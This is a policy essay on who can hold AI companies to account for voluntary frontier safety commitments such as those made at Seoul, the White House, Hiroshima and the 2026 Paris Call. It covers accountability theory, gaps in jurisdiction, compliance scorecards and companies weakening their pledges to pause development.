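# Who can hold a global AI safety commitment to account?

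## What is a commitment that reaches beyond its maker's authority?

At an AI summit held by the United Kingdom and South Korea in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen technology companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In the most demanding clause, the companies committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could find no safeguards to keep its risks below a set threshold. The full wording is in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in AGORA, a public archive of AI laws and policies.

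The clause has no geographical limit. It covers a model trained in California, Beijing or Abu Dhabi and released to users anywhere, but no court, regulator or treaty body has authority over all of those places. AI companies and governments have made several such promises since 2023. These are voluntary commitments, meaning public promises that no law required. Their claimed scope (the people, places, conduct or outcomes they cover) is often wider than the authority of anyone who might enforce them, so it is unclear who can check these promises, hear complaints or punish a breach.

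### Five questions to ask of a pledge

A reader can test any pledge of this kind by asking who made it, to whom, what standard it will be judged by, what evidence will be used, and what happens if it isn't kept. For the Seoul clause, only the first question is easy to answer. The sixteen companies made the pledge, and a few others signed later.

It is hard to say to whom the signatories made their promises. The British and South Korean governments announced the commitments, but the text is not addressed to anyone. The signatories offered "public transparency" to everyone. They also offered fuller information, but only "as appropriate", to "trusted actors", including the governments of the countries where they have their headquarters.

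The standard is a risk threshold that each company sets for itself, with outside input, and the company also judges whether the remaining risk would stay below it. Two developers could therefore build equally dangerous models, and one could stop while the other carried on, without either breaking its commitment. Signatories may also change their approach later, as long as they publish their reasons.

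Each company promised to publish a safety framework as evidence, setting out its policy for finding, measuring and limiting severe risks. It may withhold details that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. It must also explain "how, if at all" outsiders help to check that it follows the framework, so it may answer "not at all". The commitment specifies no consequences for a company that breaks it, such as a penalty or removal, and has no complaints procedure.

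*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), which counts twenty signatories, calls the clause a strong pre-commitment that puts preventing emergencies ahead of commercial pressure. The wording is strong, but a company under commercial pressure would itself decide where its threshold lies and whether its model has crossed it.

### What accountability requires

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, said in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) that the commitments would "ensure the world's leading AI companies will provide transparency and accountability". A company can provide transparency by itself, but someone else has to hold it to account.

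The standard account of accountability comes from the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, whose *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) describes it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the person or body to whom the actor must answer. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens had officials and European agencies in mind, but the definition also fits companies fairly well, since the actor can be an organisation and the forum can be anything from a court or an audit office to a journalist.

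Scholars disagree about the last element. Some think reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens sided with those who require at least the possibility of a sanction, because without it an actor is only handing over information and can walk away. But he preferred the looser word "consequences", because an ombudsman in many countries cannot punish anyone and still wins redress for people. Likewise, an audit office exposes waste, and parliament then puts pressure on the minister. An outside evaluator with no power over an AI company could similarly serve as a forum, provided that somebody with power, such as a regulator or a large customer, acted on its findings.

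Publishing information falls short of accountability, because no particular person or body has to scrutinise it and the publisher doesn't have to answer questions. Under the third version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, promised to report on its models' risks every three to six months. Readers can learn a good deal from these reports but cannot make the company answer questions about them. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund welcomed the reports but objected that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

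*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of AI governance arrangements, rates the accountability of frontier developers' voluntary commitments as "failing" because they rely only on self-reporting, without outside verification. This slightly overstates the case. Under Anthropic's policy, a third party checks each year whether the company has followed its main procedural commitments, and outside experts review its risk reports in certain circumstances. However, Anthropic appoints those experts and wrote the rule for when they are needed.

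Responsibility concerns what an actor ought to do, and a company can have a responsibility that no one is in a position to ask about. Legal liability is narrower than accountability because it exists only where a court or other authority can impose a consequence under law. Bovens thought legal accountability the least ambiguous kind because the forum works from detailed standards. But a company can be called to account without being liable for anything, as when a public inquiry questions its executives and the press reports their answers.

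Bovens distinguished forms of accountability by why an actor answers to a forum. In vertical accountability, the forum has formal power to compel the actor. Horizontal accountability is voluntary and rests on a sense of moral obligation. Bovens left open whether such arrangements fully count as accountability, since the forum often lacks the power to judge and sanction. He also described a diagonal form, in which an inspector or auditor has few powers of its own but reports to a minister or parliament that has many. The Seoul commitments are horizontal, and much of the practical argument about AI pledges concerns whether anyone can move them towards the diagonal form.

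### Three gaps between promise and authority

The reach gap arises when a company makes promises about its conduct in countries where no forum can hold it to account. A developer might have its headquarters in one country, train its models in another and serve users in a hundred more, all under a single safety framework. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* notes that developers deploy frontier models globally, while their voluntary commitments impose no jurisdictional constraints. A developer can still choose to keep its promise by applying the same safeguards in every country, but if it does not, people in most of those countries have no body that could demand an explanation.

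The outcome gap opens when an actor promises a result that depends on others. In the British press release, Anna Makanju, a vice president of OpenAI, said that the company remained committed to working with others to ensure that AI "is safe and benefits all of humanity". An executive of G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, spoke of humanity in similar terms. No developer can deliver that result alone, because it also depends on rivals, governments and users. If it fails, nobody will be able to say whose failure it was. The outcome gap extends across an industry what Bovens called the "problem of many hands" inside large organisations, where outsiders cannot work out who contributed what to a decision.

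This problem can also undermine promises that seemed free of it. Anthropic's earlier policy implied that the company would pause development and deployment if it could not keep catastrophic risks acceptably low. In February 2026 it dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* relayed one executive's explanation that promises by one company alone made little sense while competitors raced ahead. Anthropic now separates the measures it will take regardless of what others do from those it recommends to the whole industry. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, keeps that division.

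Anthropic is probably right that no single company can protect a model against the most capable state hackers. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that level of security "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. But any company can stop training a model. Whether a pause makes the world safer does depend on rivals, and Anthropic argued that pausing might make the world less safe by leaving less careful developers in the lead. Anthropic therefore withdrew a promise about its own conduct, which it had the power to keep, because it doubted that keeping it would have a good outcome.

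Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came round to it, partly because a footnote in the old policy had let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor pulled ahead without equivalent ones. The pledge had always been conditional, and they thought it better to admit this than to keep a promise the company would not follow in practice. That seems fair as a judgement on candour. But Anthropic also signed the Seoul clause, and the Seoul text gives no body a mandate to rule on whether the new policy is consistent with that promise.

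The host gap arises when a government convenes a summit and collects promises from foreign companies that it has little power to regulate. The UK government announced that it and South Korea had "secured commitment" from sixteen companies. Two of them, Naver and Samsung Electronics, are South Korean. None has its headquarters in Britain, although Google's DeepMind laboratory is in London. Under the text, companies should set their thresholds with input from "trusted actors", who include their home governments "as appropriate" but can also include others. A company could therefore choose to consult Britain, but the text does not guarantee Britain a role in overseeing the promises.

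The exercise still had some value, because the hosts got OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu to agree to the same words, which no national legislature could have done. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the result in the same press release, but added that it would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

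### Making rules and enforcing them

The size of these gaps depends on what the law allows states to do outside their borders. Ryngaert (2019), in *Jurisdiction*, defined jurisdiction as states' legal authority to set and enforce rules about acts inside or outside their territory. Kamminga (2020), in *Extraterritoriality*, described its three parts as the power to lay down legal norms, decide competing claims, and ensure compliance with the state's laws.

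A state's power to make rules reaches further than its power to enforce them. It can often make rules about conduct abroad, for instance when its own nationals are involved or its security is at stake. In the *Lotus* judgment of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice even presumed such rules lawful unless international law forbids them. But a state can generally enforce its rules only within its own borders. The British Parliament could pass a law about models trained in Beijing, and China would probably protest, but British inspectors could not enter the laboratory without China's consent.

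A state can get around part of this problem by attaching conditions to entry into its market. Ryngaert's example is the European Union's decision to include foreign airlines in its emissions trading scheme if they land at or leave from EU airports, which the EU's highest court upheld. A government could likewise set terms for any AI model offered to its residents. Anthropic noted that California, New York and the European Union have already begun to require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. The host gap is therefore narrower for deployment than for development. The Seoul clause covers both, but a country that is only a customer has little power over a company that trains a dangerous model elsewhere and never offers it for sale in that country.

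A company can make a worldwide promise about its own conduct without overstepping its authority. It directs its own staff, controls its own computers and writes its own contracts, so it can decide not to release a model anywhere without needing jurisdiction over anyone else. But it can cancel the promise as easily as it made it, unless someone else has since gained some power to hold it to the promise.

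### Borrowed institutions

Other industries have tried to create that hold through multistakeholder initiatives, in which companies, civil society groups and sometimes governments jointly set or oversee rules for business. *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020), by MSI Integrity, a non-profit that began at Harvard Law School, examined forty of them and found a common design: a governing body with several kinds of member, standards that cross borders and affect human rights, and some way of assuring the public that members comply. The Seoul commitments have a cross-border standard and some public reporting, but no joint body governs them, and creating one would not guarantee accountability. After a decade of research, MSI Integrity concluded that these initiatives are useful places for companies and their critics to learn and build trust, but have failed as tools for holding companies to account. It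 said its findings may not apply equally to every initiative, so particular ones are worth examining.

The other common reference point is the UN *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in June 2011. They have three parts: states have a duty to protect people from abuses by business, companies have a responsibility to respect human rights, and victims should have access to a remedy. The companies' responsibility applies wherever they operate, whether or not the local state meets its own duty, and is distinct from legal liability, which remains mostly a matter for national law. The principles create no new obligations in international law. According to them, international law does not generally require a home state to regulate what its companies do abroad, or forbid it from doing so if there is a recognised basis for jurisdiction. A home state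 could therefore close much of the reach gap if it wanted to. Under the principles, industry bodies and multistakeholder initiatives should also give people a way to complain when members break their commitments.

Three fields have tested these ideas for longer than AI has. Private security firms often work where the local state can enforce very little, though the people they harm are usually easier to identify than those a model might harm. The organisations that run the internet's system of names and addresses can enforce rules across borders because they control something that everyone online needs, but AI developers depend on no comparable register. Supply-chain codes rely on large buyers who can drop a supplier, whereas a frontier developer is itself a supplier, and many of its customers would struggle to replace it.

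## What have AI companies promised the world, and who was named to judge them?

Four texts contain most of the promises AI companies have made to the world since 2023. Each was made to a different audience: the White House, the G7 group of rich democracies, the hosts of the Seoul summit and, in November 2026, a meeting of leaders convened by President Emmanuel Macron of France. The promises overlap a good deal, and the later texts are a little clearer about who should look at the evidence. None of the four sets up a body that could question a company, judge it and impose a consequence.

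### Washington and Hiroshima

In July 2023, seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments at the White House. Nine more had joined by July 2024. The companies promised to have insiders and outsiders test their models before release, and to protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. They also promised to make it easier for outsiders to report flaws, to help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, and to publish what their models can and can't do.

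*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out that officials and executives negotiated these terms without public deliberation or legislation. Its "failing" grade for accountability is a little harsh on the newer company policies but fits the White House text, which gives nobody the right to demand reasons or impose consequences. A regulator might still treat a broken public promise as deception, but its power to do so would come from consumer law.

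The G7 governments published their Hiroshima code of conduct in October 2023. It recommends eleven actions for organisations that develop advanced AI, and companies don't sign it. States can join a Friends Group, but joining gives them no authority over any developer. The group's members in October 2025 included Chile, Kenya and Laos (Hiroshima AI Process, 2025).

The code does have a reporting system, which the G7 launched in February 2025 and the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs. The Hiroshima AI Process's *News & Updates* describes it as a mechanism for "checking and reporting" how volunteers apply the code. The checking is light, since each organisation answers a questionnaire about its own practices and the OECD publishes the answers. Everyone answers the same questions, so a reader can compare companies, which is hard to do with the other three texts. But the reader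 sees only what each company chose to write, and a company that never volunteers has no obligation to report.

| | White House, 2023 | Hiroshima code, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris Call, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 7 companies, later 16 | None; organisations volunteer to report | 16 companies, later 20 | 9 states and 9 companies on the Dutch list |
| Standard | Broad promises on testing, security and openness | Eleven recommended actions | Risk thresholds that each company sets | Standards that national authorities set or recognise |
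| Evidence owed | Public reports on abilities and limits | Answers to an OECD questionnaire | A safety framework and public updates, with exemptions | Disclosure of abilities, limits and known risks |
| Keeper of the register | The Biden White House; no successor named | OECD, for the reports | UK government web page | None named |
| Complaint route | None for breaches | None | None | Whistleblower channels that governments promise to offer |
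| Sanction | None | None | None | None |
| Rule for withdrawal | None; meant to last until similar regulation takes effect | None; reporting is optional | None; companies may change approach if they explain why | None |

### What "accountable" means at Seoul

The second of the Seoul commitments' three headline outcomes is that organisations "are accountable for safely developing and deploying" their frontier models. In the UK government's press release, Brian Tse, founder of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, said that the commitments "hold frontier AI developers accountable".

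The outcome is one short paragraph in the copy held by AGORA. In it, companies promise to keep their earlier commitments, including by building "internal accountability and governance frameworks", assigning roles and providing enough resources. This is worth having because a safety officer with a budget and a right to object might stop a launch that nobody outside the company would have heard about. But the officer works for the company, which can overrule the objection or abolish the post. OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team, which studied how to control future AI systems, at about the time it signed. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* notes that the dissolution triggered no accountability mechanism.

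So any outside scrutiny has to come through the third outcome, on transparency, which has an exemption that requires weighing commercial secrets against the benefit to society. Under the Seoul text, the company does this weighing itself. Balancing tests are reasonable in principle, and courts often use them, but here the company knows how disclosure would harm it, while the people who might benefit can't argue their side because they haven't seen the information. The information critics would most like to read, such as the details of a failed safety test, will often be commercially sensitive.

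The companies promised trusted actors, including their home governments, fuller information to make up for what the public doesn't see. Under the same text, companies should also consider test results from their home governments, take those governments' advice on thresholds, and align the thresholds with international agreements the governments have joined. The last of these may matter most, because if the United States and China ever agreed on a limit for dangerous capabilities, the companies of both countries would already have promised to respect it.

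In the meantime, a home government can quote the commitment when it asks a company for information, but the commitment gives it no right to an answer. Governments have not accepted any duty either, because only companies signed the text. The American, Chinese and Emirati governments did not agree to read what their developers send or to tell anyone else about it. Zhipu could report to Chinese officials and OpenAI to American ones, both in full compliance, and neither government would learn what the other knew. People in Kenya or Brazil have no part in the arrangement.

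The term "trusted actors" is undefined, so a company could choose to count a foreign testing body as one. Britain's AI Security Institute is the obvious candidate, and several developers have let it test models before release. But it can't compel access, require changes or block a launch. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* notes that no rule requires anyone to tell Parliament or the public when a developer refuses the institute access.

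The closing definitions of the Seoul text contain one requirement that an outsider could use: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." A threshold too vague to test would fail that requirement, whatever the company thought of it. The text does not specify who should be able to make the assessment.

### The qualifiers in the Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, Macron hosted the meeting at the Élysée Palace that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. About fifty people joined by video, as Stanciuc reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026). One of them was the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, whose government did not sign. Macron announced afterwards that everyone had made commitments.

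Government.nl, the Dutch government's website, has the full text of the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Both governments and companies make promises in it, and the subject changes from sentence to sentence, so readers have to check who is promising what.

The subject of the strongest sentence is "we", presumably everyone who signed. They commit to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that competent national authorities have set or recognised, and accept those authorities' oversight along with "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation". This comes closer to naming a forum than anything else in the four texts, because a national regulator with legal powers could hold a company to account in the full sense.

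The Call does not say which regulator a company should answer to. Anthropic, for example, might answer to Washington, to Paris, or to every country where it has customers. Four of the nine companies on the Dutch list (Anthropic, Hugging Face, Microsoft and OpenAI) have their headquarters in the United States. Black Forest Labs is German and Domyn is Italian, and neither Germany nor Italy is on the list, though EU law covers both companies. Only Cohere, Mistral and Synthesia have home states that signed. Where no authority has yet set a standard, companies have nothing to comply with.

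The promises specific to developers are weaker. Developers commit without qualification to disclose "model capabilities, limitations, and known risks", but they will "support" independent evaluation only where "appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". The last phrase weakens the promise most, because a company that already lets a tester of its choice examine some models for a few days could carry on as before. A critic might cite the stronger sentence about independent evaluation, and the company might reply that the more specific passage governs, but nobody has the job of deciding between them.

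Developers also promise fail-safe mechanisms to shut down model operations "within their control". Some limit of this kind is unavoidable, because once a company has published a model's weights, anyone can run a copy on their own computers, and the company can't switch those copies off. The Call does cover training and internal use, which is an advance, since a model can cause harm before its release. But developers promise only to have the mechanism. Unlike the Seoul clause, which has a trigger that each company may define loosely, the Paris Call has no trigger at all, so a company could keep its promise without ever using the mechanism.

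On incidents, the signatories say they are "committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems", but the detail under that heading is much weaker. They "recognize the value" of strengthening existing reporting arrangements and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. The Call contains no deadline, no definition of a serious incident, no requirement for anyone to receive reports, and no instructions on whom a company should contact if it dangerously loses control of a model.

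The promise to protect whistleblowers is firmer, and it comes from governments. They commit to offer secure and confidential channels through which employees and others can raise concerns about systemic risks without fear of retaliation. Nothing else in the four texts gives a person a way to bring a problem to an outside authority. But a government can promise protection only under its own laws. Norway can open a confidential line to anyone in the world, but it can't stop a Californian employer from dismissing the caller. The United States, where most of the best-known developers have their staff, made no such promise.

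### Who has signed, and who keeps the list?

Published lists of who has joined the Paris Call differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), dated 9 November, lists six states, ten companies and four civil society groups. Stanciuc reported the same six states and ten companies. The Dutch government's list, published the next day, has nine states and nine companies. It adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and omits the Japanese developer Sakana AI and the civil society groups.

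The Dutch list is the later of the two, so nine and nine is the better count. Sakana AI is missing from the Dutch list and may have withdrawn or been left off through a clerical error. Neither government gives a reason, and both lists carry the same signing date.

A treaty normally has a depositary, a government or organisation that keeps the official text and records who has joined or left. The Paris Call has none. The Canadian page describes the statement as open to new endorsements and "being updated", without identifying who updates it. The published versions also differ. The Dutch version and the host's own, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), include verification among the matters on which signatories want urgent results. The Canadian version omits it, probably because a late edit didn't reach the Canadian government.

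The Seoul commitments did better on this point. The UK government's page for them is a single public register, which officials last updated on 7 February 2025 to add new organisations. It records who joined, but because the commitments have no procedure for leaving, it can't show whether a company still considers itself bound.

### CeSIA's criticism

Stanciuc reports that the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), a non-profit in Paris, criticized the Call for lacking effective enforcement. Stanciuc also notes that there are no shared risk limits. None of the signatories appears to have publicly answered the criticism.

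In *The AI industry is where banking was in 2006*, CeSIA had already argued for replacing voluntary commitments with binding ones, and gave itself eighteen months to build the institutional capacity to do so. It wanted precise risk thresholds, disclosure required by law, evaluation that doesn't depend on the companies' goodwill, and international coordination so that no company would have to choose "between caution and survival". A funding appeal on Manifund, a website for charitable grants, explains that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each measure danger differently in their frameworks, so one company's risk threshold can't easily be used to test another's conduct.

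Yi Zeng, who directs a Chinese centre for long-term AI research, had made much the same point on the day of the Seoul announcement, welcoming the commitments but saying that thresholds needed to be "interoperable". Two and a half years later, the Paris signatories promised to work towards a common framework for evaluation and risk management. This partly meets the objection, although companies that measured risk in the same way could still each decide how much risk to accept.

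In September 2025, CeSIA helped launch the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations. The call urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits with "robust enforcement mechanisms". The campaign says these limits should build on the companies' existing voluntary promises and enforce them. The Paris Call came seven weeks before the end-of-2026 deadline and contains no red line.

Other safety groups signed, and the Canadian list includes SaferAI and Yoshua Bengio's organisation, LawZero. CeSIA is right about the current text, but these groups may have judged that a weak agreement that includes governments would be easier to strengthen as signatories.

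### When the forum changes

All four texts depended on the interest of particular governments, which could be lost when those governments changed. In October 2023, three months after the White House commitments, President Joe Biden issued an executive order on AI that required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the federal government. His successor, Donald Trump, revoked it in January 2025.

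The revocation ended a legal duty but didn't affect the companies' promises, which came before the order and didn't depend on it. No company is known to have formally withdrawn them. However, the officials who negotiated the promises had left, and no agency inherited the deal because it had no basis in statute.

The companies said they intended their promises to last until regulation covering substantially the same issues came into force. California now requires developers to report serious incidents, which covers some of those issues. One company could plausibly argue that its promise has therefore expired, and another that its promise remains in force until Congress acts, but there is no one to decide which is right.

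Something similar happened to the Seoul commitments within nine months. Companies had promised to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, in France in February 2025, which made it the natural place for others to examine them. By then Britain had a new government and the French hosts had different priorities. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that participants hastily organised the presentations on the frameworks themselves and held them offsite in hotels.

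In the summit's closing statement, carried by the newswire CNW (2025), countries including China "note the voluntary commitments" from the earlier summits. Diplomats use "note" to acknowledge something without committing to it. Britain, which had collected the promises, and the United States both declined to sign the statement.

The 2026 Paris Call credits both the Hiroshima process and the Seoul commitments with laying the groundwork for cooperation, but its signatories did not take over responsibility for either. It does not mention the White House commitments. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have made overlapping promises to three successive gatherings of officials, and none has claimed the right to ask about the promises made to the previous one.

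### The case for voluntary texts

The most obvious advantage of voluntary texts is speed. The Seoul commitments came six months after the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England. The EU's AI Act has moved much more slowly. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* reports that by early 2025 only three of the 27 member states had designated both of the national authorities the Act requires. The standards bodies had repeatedly missed their dates, and the EU had extended the final deadlines to late 2027. In the meantime, a promise with no sanction is better than nothing, provided legislators don't treat it as a reason to wait.

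Voluntary commitments also leave room to experiment. In 2024 nobody knew what a good safety framework looked like, and a legislature that set legal thresholds might well have chosen the wrong measurements. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar then at the University of Toronto, praised the Seoul commitments for "offering flexibility to allow for change as the landscape evolves". Ben Garfinkel, who directs the Centre for the Governance of AI, expected the commitments to speed up work on shared standards, help the public judge individual companies and inform policy.

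Most of the people quoted in the British press release had signed the commitments or had good reason to be polite about them. Still, Garfinkel's last prediction has held up fairly well, since California, New York and the European Union later required the kind of framework that companies had first written voluntarily. Even *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, which gives the voluntary system its worst ratings, acknowledges that the developers have invested more in safety infrastructure than any law required.

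The best argument for the Seoul text is that it reached companies in several countries. Zhipu, from China, signed it alongside Google and Meta, as did G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. A treaty would have required their governments to settle who could inspect whom, which might have taken a decade or failed altogether. The companies could sign without any state giving up authority over its own territory. People inside each country can also cite the common text. A Chinese researcher who thinks Zhipu is being careless can quote the company's own promise, which is likely to be better received in Beijing than a British or American law.

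That advantage has shrunk. Of the sixteen original Seoul companies, only Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI are on either list for the Paris Call. Zhipu and the two Emirati signatories are absent, and so are Google, Meta, Amazon and xAI. Some may have missed the meeting, and the list was still open afterwards. But the Paris Call places companies under the oversight of national authorities, which may make it harder for companies in different legal systems to sign than a text that lets each company set its own limits.

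## Have AI companies kept their promises?

The pledges did not assign anyone to judge compliance, so academics and campaigners have taken on the job themselves, working mostly from what the companies publish. The largest American developers can show that they did much of what they promised, while many smaller signatories have little evidence that they did. Several companies have also rewritten their most burdensome promises.

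### Scoring the White House commitments

The most thorough check is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which covers the commitments made in 2023 and 2024. It scores all sixteen signatories on evidence that the companies had made public by the end of 2024. It divides the eight commitments into thirty yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, making 480 judgements each, and agreed on about three-quarters of them. The whole team settled the rest.

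The companies' average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, although Apple had signed only five months before evidence collection ended. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises suited the first group's existing business better. If so, the scores partly measure what companies would have done anyway. Every company got the point for reporting what its models can do, which companies already have a commercial reason to advertise.

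The companies did worst on securing model weights, with an average of 17% and eleven scores of zero. However, the paper's detailed table gives full marks to one of those eleven, the data company Palantir. That would raise the average to 23%, which would still be the lowest for any commitment.

One of the three indicators behind that figure is whether the company has "a robust insider threat detection program", meaning a way to detect employees trying to steal the weights. Anthropic got the point because it had publicly described such a programme. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI got zero. Under the scoring rules, a zero means only that the researchers found no company document that was good enough evidence of a programme. Google may have no programme, in which case it broke its promise, but that would be surprising for a company that has guarded trade secrets for decades. It may instead have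 one that it hasn't described publicly. The companies had promised to run these programmes but not to describe them, and a detailed description might help a thief.

A score of zero is harder to excuse when the promise involved telling people something. Eight companies scored zero on their commitment to reward people who report flaws, and such a reward only works if outsiders know about it. The companies also promised to publish safety evaluations of major new models, but only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI earned the point for doing so. For the other eleven, the apparent failure to publish comes close to a breach in itself, unless they had released no model covered by the promise or the researchers missed a document.

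Some of the high marks are also generous. The average for labelling AI-generated sound and images was 92%, largely because companies that make neither passed automatically. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, although Wang and colleagues acknowledge that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The 53% is therefore best read as the share of indicators that companies could document in public. The true rate of kept promises could be higher or lower.

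### The Seoul deadline

The Seoul commitments are easier to check in one respect, because the safety frameworks were due by the Paris summit of February 2025. The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, graded the sixteen original signatories just after the deadline and found that ten, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not fully kept the promise. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F.

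A company could publish something without fulfilling every part of the commitments. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, summarised the same tracker as showing that six companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly complied and six had fallen short. This suggests that about ten of the sixteen had published something, including xAI, whose document was a draft.

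By December 2025, twelve companies had frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR, an American non-profit that tests frontier models, helped to invent this kind of policy. Two of the twelve, Magic and Nvidia, signed later, so ten of the original sixteen signatories had a framework, about as many as at the deadline.

According to METR's public register, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six companies had published no safety framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices but had not published a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework only for AI that runs on its devices.

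The deadline seems to have worked for companies that were willing to publish. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and G42 all released their frameworks in the week or so before the summit, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that the number of companies with a framework more than doubled during the year. The deadline had much less effect on the others once it had passed. In June 2026, more than a year late, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had not published a framework.

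### Publishing a framework and following it

A company can publish a safety framework and then ignore it, or write one so vague that nobody can tell whether the company is following it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%. A framework that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 51%.

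Those numbers are low partly because the standard is high. The researchers, who work for the non-profit SaferAI, judged documents a year or two old against the standards of industries that have managed danger for decades. They did not test whether companies followed their own documents. More importantly here, they found that most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for serious steps like pausing development, which makes it hard to tell later whether a company kept its commitment.

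xAI's framework is an example. It sets numerical limits for some risks, but it also allows that the expected benefits of releasing a model "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark". A model could exceed the limit, xAI could release it, and the company could still say that it had followed its framework. At OpenAI, a safety advisory group recommends whether the safeguards are good enough for release, and the company's leaders may reject its advice.

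Anthropic provides the best-documented case of a company acting on its framework. Its earlier policy required stricter safeguards once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. In May 2025 the company put those safeguards in place, although it wasn't sure that its models had reached that threshold. They included classifiers, programs that screen what users type and what the model answers. No law required the safeguards. The evidence is Anthropic's own account, though users could see some of the results. Anthropic also described the cost as reasonable, so the episode is little evidence of what the company would do if following its policy were ruinous.

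### The July 2026 grades

The broadest assessment of company conduct is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose fourth edition came out in July. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six broad areas, and the institute averaged the grades. The experts used evidence gathered up to 3 June on 37 indicators, ranging from tests for dangerous abilities to the treatment of whistleblowers.

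| Company | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework | Own framework published by June 2026 | Signed the Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | Yes | Yes, as Google |
| Meta | D+ | C- | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | No | Yes, as Zhipu |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | No | No |
| xAI | F | D | Yes | Yes |
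| DeepSeek | F | F | No | No |
| Mistral | F | F | No | Yes |

The grades are expert opinions. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator, and some didn't grade every area. The institute keeps the individual grades confidential and can't verify what companies report about themselves. Small differences in the overall grades therefore mean little. OpenAI's overall grade is a C in the table of results but a C+ in the accompanying text.

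The institute has also long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risks from AI, and it publishes the index to create "reputational pressure". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* pointed out that several of the reviewers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, share its concerns. One indicator records whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. A company could therefore lose credit for declining to endorse the statement even if it had kept all its promises.

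Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises open models. Mistral publishes its model weights, so its customers can adjust the models and add whatever safety controls they need. It also argued that letting a handful of companies decide in private what is safe for everyone else is itself dangerous.

This is a fair complaint about the parts of the index that test a model before a customer has added any controls, but a poor answer on safety frameworks. Mistral promised at Seoul to publish one, and Meta did so even though it also released model weights. If anything, a company that cannot recall a model has more reason to explain beforehand how it decides the model is safe to release. Mistral also didn't answer the institute's survey, which might have been a good place to make its case.

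### Four promises to pause

The finding that drew the most attention was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided" earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Anyone can check this by comparing the old and new policies, without relying on the reviewers' judgment. The comparison broadly supports the finding, though the four companies did rather different things.

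Anthropic has made the clearest change to its promises. In February 2026, it dropped a pledge that, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, "implicitly" required it to "temporarily pause training" if its models became too capable for its safeguards. It now says it will consider a pause in certain circumstances, which depend partly on its competitors. It may also justify going ahead partly by comparing its models and safeguards with theirs. If that comparison plays a major role in a decision, the decision must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors.

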